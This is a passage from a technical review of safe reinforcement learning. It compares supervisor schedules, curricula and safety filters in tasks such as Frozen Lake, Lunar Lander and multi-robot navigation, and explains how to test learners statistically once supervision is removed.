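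The library contains three controllers. Two are *soft resets*, which put the learner back on the square it occupied one step earlier. One acts next to the water and the other from two squares away, and both allow an average of one rescue per ten episodes. The third is a *hard reset*, which acts next to the water, sends the learner back to the start, and allows no rescues.

Turchetta and colleagues trained ten new learners under each form of supervision and tested them without a supervisor. They also repeated the whole search for a rule three times, and the results are averages.

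| Supervision during training | Success alone | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sequence | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset next to the water | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset two squares away | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0.0% | 0 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 57.4% | 0 |
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |

The learned sequence starts with a soft reset and then switches to the hard one. The earlier curriculum method has to test the controllers again with every learner, which leaves less time for useful training.

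Soft resets help at first because they let a learner that makes frequent mistakes keep going. Over the whole of training, the unsupervised learners fell into the water about once every 36 steps, which is barely more than the number of steps it takes to reach the goal. A learner with soft resets loses only a step or two per mistake, so it reaches the goal much sooner and learns that there is a goal to aim for.

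Later, the same leniency holds the learner back. In these experiments the penalty for a rescue could not exceed 0.5, and it could fall when the learner stayed within its limit. Suppose a shortcut beside the water saves eight moves, worth 0.08 in reward, but leads to a rescue 12% of the time. With a soft reset, rescues reduce the reward by at most about 0.06 on average, so the learner still gains by taking the shortcut. With a hard reset, the learner also needs about 30 moves to get back after each rescue, which raises the average loss to about 0.10, more than the shortcut saves. Without any supervisor, if half of the slips that led to rescues ended in the water, the learner would lose the goal's reward of 6 in 6% of attempts, an average loss of 0.36.

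The published returns fit this explanation. If they are plain sums of rewards, as in the paper's definition of the task, they can be used to calculate the average number of moves per episode. Learners trained with the soft reset next to the water succeeded 85% of the time, which would give an average return of 5.10 without the penalty for moving. Their actual return was 4.84, and the difference corresponds to about 26 moves. Their successful trips would have averaged only about 31 moves even if their failed episodes had taken none. Learners trained with the learned sequence averaged 39 moves per episode, so they probably took longer and safer routes.

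The hard reset fails for the opposite reason. A beginner keeps approaching the water and going back to the start, so it never reaches the goal or receives the reward it needs to learn the route. These learners didn't become safe either. Their average return of −0.22 corresponds to about 22 moves per episode, and since none of the episodes ended at the goal, most of them probably ended in the water. The hard reset's limit of zero rescues satisfies the condition for eventual safety, but that guarantee doesn't help a learner that hasn't found a policy that meets the limit.

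After a period of soft resets, the learner can already reach the goal. A hard reset delays it but doesn't prevent it from finding the reward, and gives it an incentive to avoid the water. All the controllers intervene on the squares next to the water, so even the most successful learners' own actions had never taken effect there. These learners succeeded by avoiding those squares, and may not have learned what to do after slipping onto one.

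### What training wheels teach

Research on children supports the idea that a safety aid can hide what the learner needs to learn, though it also weakens the bicycle example itself. In *Learning to Cycle*, Mercê, Catela and colleagues (2025) taught 50 children aged three to seven who could not yet ride. One group practised for six sessions with training wheels. The other used balance bikes, which have no pedals, so the child pushes along with both feet. Both groups then had four sessions on ordinary bicycles. After the first of these, 68% of the balance-bike group could start, ride and brake unaided, compared with 16% of the training-wheel group. By the end, all of the balance-bike group could do so, compared with 77% of the training-wheel group.

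Mercê, Davids and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *Learning to Cycle*, an earlier paper from the same programme. They explain that training wheels let a child practise pedalling without experiencing the bicycle's instability. When the training wheels come off, the child experiences it for the first time and stiffens the arms and trunk, which makes balancing harder. On a balance bike, the child can wobble from the first session and put a foot down when necessary.

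Soft resets resemble training wheels because they let the learner practise reaching the goal without facing the full consequences of a mistake. The comparison is limited because a child on a balance bike also has less to learn at once, and neither study tested a parent who catches a falling child. Still, it suggests that a designer should ask which part of the task each controller removes. In Frozen Lake, adding the hard reset restored some of the consequences of a mistake while still preventing the fall.

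### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the learner fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a flat pad. The ground on either side is rugged and changes every episode. The learner observes only the spacecraft's horizontal and vertical position, its speed and tilt, and whether its legs are touching the ground. Because it can't sense how far the spacecraft is from the rugged ground, it can land safely every time only by landing on the pad.

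The two controllers surround the approach with a funnel. The pad extends from −0.2 to 0.2 on the horizontal axis, and off to either side a controller acts when the craft's height $y$ satisfies

$$y \le a\,(|x| - 0.2)$$

The Narrow controller has $a = 20$ and the Wide controller has $a = 0.5$. At $x = 0.3$, just outside the pad, Narrow acts at any height up to 2, while Wide acts only below 0.05. Narrow therefore keeps the craft almost directly above the pad, and Wide lets it drift a long way before acting. Above the pad, both also act if the craft is close to the ground and falling too fast or tilting too far. After a rescue, the craft is level and motionless.

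Turchetta and colleagues report these averages for ten learners under each form of supervision, tested alone.

| Supervision during training | Success alone | Failure alone | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sequence | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| None | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

(The two rates for Narrow add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong. In the repeated experiments, Narrow learners failed about 24% of the time.)

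The learned sequence starts with Narrow and then switches to Wide. Narrow makes a good landing easier to discover, but its learners never visit large parts of the space around the pad, so their progress stops early. With Wide, they see more of that space but learn slowly at first. The switch works much like SafeExplorer's growing region, except that it happens in one step and its timing depends on the learner's progress.

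Supervision reduced failures during training by a factor of about 770, but did not eliminate them, because these controllers can't prevent every crash. When the learners flew alone, those trained with the learned sequence failed somewhat more often than those that had never had a supervisor. This difference may not be real, because when Turchetta and colleagues repeated the experiment with three independently trained teachers, the success rate was 89.2% with the learned sequence and 88.5% without supervision.

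The clearer result is that the choice of supervisor affects how well the learner performs after the supervisor is removed. The Narrow supervisor had the fewest training failures but produced the least reliable landers. The learned sequence had slightly more training failures and far better results, so training failures alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Ending support while the last supervisor is still on

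The learned sequences end with the controller that most resembles the real task. In Frozen Lake, the hard reset makes a mistake a serious setback, as falling into the water would be. In Lunar Lander, the Wide funnel lets the lander use most of the sky. However, the final controllers still prevent nearly every accident until the last training step, and are then removed all at once. CISR has no stage in which the supervisor intervenes with decreasing probability, ignores mild dangers, or lets the learner practise alone.

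The results show that sudden removal need not be disastrous. CISR's learners coped with it much better than those of Carr and colleagues, perhaps because CISR penalized its learners for each rescue. The tasks and algorithms also differ, so we can't tell from these results how much the penalty contributed.

Turchetta and colleagues did not add a final fade to CISR, so the effect of one is unknown. It might reduce the 10.5% of failed landings by letting learners practise outside the funnel, but some of that practice would end in crashes. They also didn't compare their learned rules with a schedule chosen by hand. In Lunar Lander, the search began by trying all four ways of ordering two controllers, and an engineer might have found Narrow followed by Wide the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the sequence matters and that the teacher can find a good one, but weaker evidence that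 a designer needs such a long search.

### Learners with other sensors and networks

The search is easier to justify if its result works for learners that took no part in it. Turchetta and colleagues tested this by applying the Lunar Lander rule to two new kinds of learner without searching again. One had noisy readings of its position, with a typical error of 2.5% of the pad's width, and the other had a neural network with one hidden layer instead of two.

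| Learner | Success alone, learned sequence | Success alone, no supervisor | Training failures, learned sequence | Training failures, no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2% | 88.5% | 1.7 | 1,251 |
| Noisy position | 83.4% | 86.0% | 2.6 | 1,696 |
| One hidden layer | 92.1% | 94.5% | 1.9 | 1,175 |

The learned sequence kept almost all of its advantage during training. Acting alone, the new learners had a success rate two or three percentage points lower than unsupervised learners, a difference close to the variation between repetitions. The sequence also remained clearly better than either controller alone for the one-layer learners, and better than Narrow for the noisy ones. Its advantage over Wide with the noisy learners was smaller (83.4% against 78.8%).

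Turchetta and colleagues had to give the noisy learners a third more training steps and raise the maximum penalty for breaking a limit from 120 to 160. The controllers still had exact readings of the craft's position, like those a motion-capture system in a laboratory would provide. This arrangement is realistic, and it makes training safer than if the supervisor relied on the learner's own sensors.

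All of these learners flew the same simulated craft to the same pad. Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding a rule in simulation and then using it to train physical robots, but they did not test this. Such a transfer would be much harder, because the rule's thresholds depend on the learner's speed of learning and its returns, and both may differ on a physical robot.

### Later work with a single learner

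Most of the follow-up work tries to get the benefits of a curriculum without training extra learners. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (2025), Toonen and Simão object to CISR's need for these learners and to its narrow idea of safety. The second objection is fair because CISR counts only visits to unsafe states that end the episode, so it can't represent a small penalty that the learner may sometimes accept.

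Toonen and Simão's alternative changes the layout of the hazards in seven steps, from an easy task to the real one. The learner moves on either at fixed times or, in a second version, after enough training periods in which it finished the task at a low enough expected cost. With a standard algorithm, the second version had the lowest total cost above the limit in the three hardest tasks, mostly because it avoided a burst of costs early in training. But with two of the four algorithms they tried, many learners never met the standard, so they never reached the real task. Toonen and Simão noticed that many learners advanced at similar times, and suggested using those times to design a better fixed schedule. That would be a simple way to learn from earlier learners, much as CISR does.

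Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also change the task rather than the learner's actions. Their method, SCG, first looks for tasks the learner can do at low safety cost, then for tasks with high rewards, and finally moves towards the real tasks while requiring both. In a maze with a hazardous area between the start and the final goals, a conventional curriculum moved the practice goals straight through the hazard, while SCG moved most of them around it.

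In three simulated navigation tasks, SCG's typical learner finished with no safety cost and the highest success rate. When Koprulu and colleagues removed the first phase in the hardest task, several runs ended with unsafe policies. The order of practice can therefore affect how safe a learner becomes, even when no supervisor steps in. SCG can't stop a violation once the learner is heading for one, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on total violations during training. It may also take several rounds to find safe tasks if the initial ones are dangerous.

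A curriculum can also end with the real task. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023) tested the CLiC curriculum, in which a generous cost limit tightens until it matches the limit in deployment. They compared fixed schedules with an adaptive one, which tightens the limit only after the learner's return and costs have settled. In a task where a simulated car had to press the right button while avoiding hazards, every schedule led to a higher return than training under the strict limit throughout, at a similar final cost, and the adaptive schedule did best. This approach avoids a sudden change at the end of training, but Shperberg and colleagues intend it for simulators and for laboratories with extra supervision.

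In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) likewise tighten constraints gradually towards those of deployment, and apply the idea to shortening the written reasoning of language models.

Neither these methods nor SRATRL (2026) trains a series of learners to discover when one kind of rescue should replace another. Sootla and colleagues, who schedule a safety budget for one learner, sensibly recommend adjusting the schedule during training when the task is new and the designer knows little about it, and learning a curriculum in advance when it can carry over from another task. They also suggest adding reset controllers to their method, which currently lets the learner continue after it breaks a constraint.

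## Testing the learner without support

To find out whether a learner can act safely alone, a designer has to freeze its policy, switch off every supervisor and count the violations. Records from training can't replace this test. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots to cross a shared arena while a safety filter corrected their actions. When they removed the filter from policies trained with SAC, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision.

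A low intervention rate can also mislead. By the end of training, Daneshmand and colleagues' Ant learners hardly ever needed the recovery policy, yet they fell in 12% of episodes when acting without it. The learner's own return is not enough to judge safety either. In one set of unsupported tests on Go1, SafeExplorer's learners had higher returns than learners trained with masking alone (5,173 against 4,198) but fell more often (1,005 times against 845). A test should therefore report violations alongside return.

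### Four groups of learners

The test needs four groups of learners: never supervised, always supervised, abruptly released and gradually released. The always-supervised group keeps full support until training ends. The abruptly released group loses it partway through and trains alone for the rest.

All four groups should use the same network, task reward and number of training steps, and each should be run with several random seeds. Steps on which the supervisor acted count towards the total. If the supervised groups are penalized for interventions, the never-supervised group needs an adequate penalty for real violations, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of the penalty.

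The abruptly and gradually released groups should also spend the same amount of time acting alone. Carr and colleagues gave their abruptly released learners 4,000 episodes alone. The gradually released learners did better, and if their fade was linear, they had only half as much unsupported practice. In that case, releasing the abrupt group 2,000 episodes before the end would have given both groups the same amount.

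The policy must not learn during the test. The designer also has to decide whether to keep the random variation in actions that training uses for exploration. Daneshmand and colleagues tested policies with and without this variation, but the results that matter are those for the version the designer plans to deploy.

Switching off every supervisor means also removing less obvious ones, such as ropes that carry some of the robot's weight or a program that estimates its position. Gadipudi and colleagues flew small quadrotors without a safety filter, but a motion-capture system still measured each drone's position. Those flights are evidence that the drones can fly without the filter, but they don't show how well the drones would fly using their own sensors.

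Each learner should be tested twice from the same starting positions, once with the supervisor on and once with it off. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a study of safety filters for robot policies, pairs episodes this way. In one comparison of 500 pairs, the filter made 122 episodes safe and 7 unsafe, which raised the share of safe episodes from 40.4% to 63.4%. The 95% interval for the gain ran from 19.0 to 27.2 percentage points. Without pairing, an interval that narrow would have required about twice as many episodes. Pairing also identifies the seven episodes that the filter made unsafe, which a comparison of averages would hide.

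### How many episodes to run

Suppose a learner completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the learner completes $n$ episodes without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about $3/n$. After 100 such episodes the rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000. If there is one failure in $n$ episodes, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

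The episodes must be independent and resemble the conditions in which the learner will work. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, 3,000 runs from one starting position all repeat the same episode. Gadipudi and colleagues' best policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, which gives an upper limit of 0.17% on the collision rate across all settings. But there were six settings with 300 episodes each, so the limit for any one setting is 1%. On real drones, 17 of 18 flights went as planned, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%.

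These limits apply to policies that already exist. To judge a withdrawal schedule, the designer needs to train many learners with it, because one learner can pass 3,000 episodes while another trained the same way fails. Even if all ten learners in a test pass, the schedule's failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Repeated testing can also make a learner look safer than it is. Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. This is a good way to track a learner's progress, but choosing the version with the fewest failures and reporting that result as its failure rate would be a mistake. If twenty versions each fail in 3% of episodes, there is a 62% chance that at least one will complete 100 test episodes without failing. The chosen version therefore needs a final test on new episodes.

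Comparing two schedules also takes more data than most studies collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%, a designer needs about 770 episodes per group, and more if learners within a group vary.

An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using cautious limits in later decisions can backfire. Suppose the choice is between a learner with no failures in 100 episodes and a supervised robot known to fail 1% of the time. Treating the learner's upper limit of 3% as its failure rate favours the supervised robot, though the learner may well be safer. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information, which for a robot could include its record in simulation.

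### When a failure is unaffordable

If one crash would destroy the machine, the designer should test the learner in a simulator first. The designer can also start the learner in a dangerous situation there instead of waiting for one to occur. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method in which the tester replays a recorded sequence of actions that leads to the edge of danger, then lets the learner take over. Other tests start slightly before or after that point.

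Suppose a learner gets into danger once in 200 episodes and escapes half the time. Its failure rate is 0.25%, so 1,200 ordinary episodes would contain about three failures, while 100 episodes started at the edge of danger would contain about 50. Starting at the edge of danger shows how well the learner escapes but not how often it gets into danger, so the designer needs both kinds of test. If the simulator leaves out a hazard, both tests will make the learner look safer than it is.

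On the real machine, the designer can leave a dependable supervisor on and count every episode with an intervention as a failure. This normally overstates the danger, because the learner behaves just as it would alone until the first intervention, and some interventions will have been unnecessary. For example, a robot rescued 5 cm from a ledge might have turned back by itself. If 3,000 episodes pass without an intervention, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.1%. CISR's backup controller makes tests stricter in a similar way.

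The substitute can also understate the danger. It misses hazards the supervisor doesn't recognise and help that never registers as an intervention, such as a rope that constantly steadies the robot. Counting steps instead of episodes would bring back the distortions in SRATRL's intervention rate. Triggering the supervisor closer to the danger would cause fewer false alarms but leave less room for a rescue.

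### Separating dependence from incompetence

A learner that fails alone may simply be bad at the task. The never-supervised group provides the standard for comparison. In Könighofer and colleagues' game, having a shield during the test was worth 208 wins to the snake trained behind a strict shield with no penalty, but only 43 to the snake trained without one:

$$(906 - 698) - (913 - 870) = 165$$

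The difference, 165 wins per 1,000 games, is a reasonable measure of dependence. The calculation is often simpler for violations. If the supervisor prevents all of them, the designer only has to compare the two groups' failure rates without the supervisor.

A learner whose supervisor is removed abruptly is fairly compared with one that never had a supervisor and trained for the same number of steps. If both fail in 20% of episodes, neither has learned the task well enough, and both need more training or a better reward. If the never-supervised learner fails in 20% but the released learner fails in 40%, the extra 20 points come from training with a supervisor.

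To find out whether the rise lasts, the designer can keep training the released learner alone and test frozen copies at intervals. The rise is temporary if the rate falls back to that of the never-supervised learner. The designer should fix the length of this extra training in advance, because otherwise they could keep extending it in the hope that the rate will fall.

Even a temporary rise in the failure rate can cause many failures. If the rate starts at 40% and halves every 100 episodes, the learner will fail about 58 times before it becomes safe. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it could rule out the method on a real robot.

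### Four causes of failure on release

If the supervised learners do worse alone than the never-supervised ones, there are four likely causes, and several can affect the same learner.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The learner never met the dangerous states | It copes from ordinary starts but fails when it starts near danger | Practice in those states, or imitation of the supervisor there |
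| Rescues cost it nothing | It still proposes many unsafe actions while the supervisor is on | A penalty, a limit on rescues, or values learned only from executed actions |
| The supervisor had information the learner lacks | Its failures stop when it gets the same information | A new sensor, a memory of past observations, or more cautious behaviour |
| The supervisor changed the dynamics | The same action moves the robot differently once support ends | Practice under weaker and more varied support |

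Checking for rescues that carried no penalty for the learner takes the least work, because it only requires a record of what the learner proposed during training. The other checks are easiest to run in a simulator.

Gadipudi and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the first two causes. They replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only for actions that the robots executed and so avoids the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. They also used *distillation*, which trains the policy to copy the filter's calculated responses to computer-generated states in which robots are about to collide, so no robot has to enter those states.

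They trained each version with three robots and tested it without the filter, first with three robots and then with sixteen.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Switching from SAC to IQL removed most of the collisions with three robots, which suggests that unpenalized rescues were the main cause. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so this isn't a perfect test. Distillation eliminated the remaining 8%, which fits the explanation that the learner had never encountered the dangerous states. With sixteen robots, neither algorithm worked without distillation, since training had contained no crowds. Distillation alone gave the safest policy with sixteen robots, but fewer of them reached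 their goals (92.6%, compared with 99.6% for IQL with distillation).

Adding a penalty does not reliably solve the problem of unpenalised rescues. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained teams with CBF-RL's safety reward, which had worked well for a single robot. In the same setting as the table, with three robots and four obstacles, these teams collided in 44% of episodes, and only 11.4% of robots reached their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the reward penalises a robot for approaching anything, and every route through a crowded crossing brings it close to something.

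*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* contains a formal guarantee for penalties. If $\bar V$ is the probability of a violation, with later violations counting for less, the released policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar V(\hat\pi) \le \bar V(\mu) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the backup policy that performs the rescues, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner falls short of the best possible score on the penalised training task. With a backup that fails 0.5% of the time and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 1.5%. But in a realistic task nobody knows the best possible score, so the designer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ and still has to run the test.

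Missing information is harder to fix by training. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter used the position and proposed action of every robot, while each deployed robot sensed only what was nearby and had no access to its neighbours' proposed actions. Their analysis offers a cautious solution in which every robot does half of the work of avoiding each neighbour, so that no pair collides, whatever actions the robots propose.

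In tests with three robots and four obstacles, policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes, while those with local sensing had no collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two kinds of policy also used different networks, which may explain the result. A fair test would compare the same network in a simulator with and without the information that local sensing leaves out.

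The designer can detect a change in the dynamics by repeating the same safe actions with and without support and comparing how the robot moves. Hu and colleagues' humanoid would probably have failed this check when the arm was high, because the ropes helped to balance it. A learner that fails has to practise its ordinary movements again, including those that were never dangerous.

### Prolonging the fade or restoring support

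Withdrawing the supervisor over a longer period makes sense when the learner has met too few dangerous states and its failure rate is still falling. It may also help when the supervisor changed the dynamics. It will not provide missing information, and it is a slow and inefficient way to teach a learner that rescues carry a penalty. If the failure rate has stopped falling, continuing the same schedule is unlikely to help.

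Restoring support protects the robot while the designer looks for the cause of a failed test. The safest approach is to restore both the supervisor and the saved policy from the last stage at which the learner passed its tests, because a policy that has since trained alone may have changed too much for the old supervisor to suit it.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) gives an example of a poor match, with policies learned from demonstrations. A filter based on a control barrier function often pushed the robot into unfamiliar states, from which the policy struggled to recover. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a 37% higher success rate. Slowing down works only when it makes the robot safer, as it often does for a robot arm near a person but not for a robot in mid-jump.

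### The case for keeping the filter

The remaining choice is to keep a filter permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) argues for this. It assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable violation and leaves all other actions unchanged. It also assumes that every episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the reward and the environment's rules never change.

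Under these assumptions, training is free of violations, and any algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. The best filtered policy earns as much as the best safe policy, because the filter never changes the best safe policy's actions and so leaves its earnings the same. No filtered policy can earn more, since the filter makes all behaviour safe.

The theorem covers the learner and the filter together, so a learner can be optimal under it while still proposing unsafe actions, as long as the filter replaces each one with the best action. Such a learner can be dangerous when the filter is removed.

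Oh and colleagues tested the idea in two tasks with a simulated car, using five random seeds. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then come to a stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in training, and its final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

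*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), by Wu, Yang and colleagues, extends the argument to robots with opponents. Three of its authors also worked on the earlier study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The theorem again assumes perfect filters and also requires both players to use safe policies. Under these conditions, neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy.

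In the main experiment, two simulated four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a field, and a robot lost if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Wu and colleagues' method, S2C, used the same filter, a learned approximation, in training and in the games. Its robots won 76.5% of their games, compared with 56.0% for the best of eight alternatives. Even with the filter on, they committed violations in 10.0% of games.

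Four of the alternatives had trained without a filter and received S2C's filter only for the games. In this symmetric game, adding the filter raised their safe rates by as much as 22.4 percentage points but hardly improved their win rates. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, it lowered the win rates of three of the four. One method's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0% without the method becoming any safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions it had to override.

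Wu and colleagues also tested S2C on a real robot against a human opponent. S2C succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, with two unsafe trials as attacker and one as defender. The strongest alternative succeeded in five trials as attacker and six as defender. Wu and colleagues report no test of S2C's learners with the filter off, so the study cannot show whether those learners needed the filter.

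A third study supports the advice to train with a filter that will stay on after training. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy and a learned filter together on a simulated car. The car had no violations and an average return of 19.20. When the policy trained without the filter's corrections, the return dropped to 8.96 and the safe rate to 98.4%. A designer who withdraws a filter and puts it back after the learner fails the test may run into the same problem, unless the learner trains further with it on.

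### When keeping the filter is not possible

Some supervisors cannot be deployed. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter, for example, needs every robot's state and proposed action at every step. Its calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available. These figures exclude the time needed to collect the data. Each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds to run, regardless of team size.

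The other objection is that real filters are too cautious. The theorems do little to resolve this because they assume a filter that never blocks a safe action. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, while their benchmark provides more than 40 observations. Larger systems therefore need approximations, which can block safe actions and miss unsafe ones.

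A filter also needs a fallback for when no safe action is left. Zhang and colleagues' filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. When a strong push makes their simulated humanoid lose its balance near a person, the robot falls away from the person. In tests with such pushes, the robot stayed clear of the protected area in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 21.5% without a filter. They state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee.

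Their filter is a small neural network that needs no model of the robot and no planning at run time, and they demonstrated it on a real humanoid. So even if the training supervisor has to stay in the laboratory, a designer may be able to deploy a simpler one. The learner should start training with the simpler filter before the original supervisor is withdrawn, so that it can adapt to the filter it will have after deployment.
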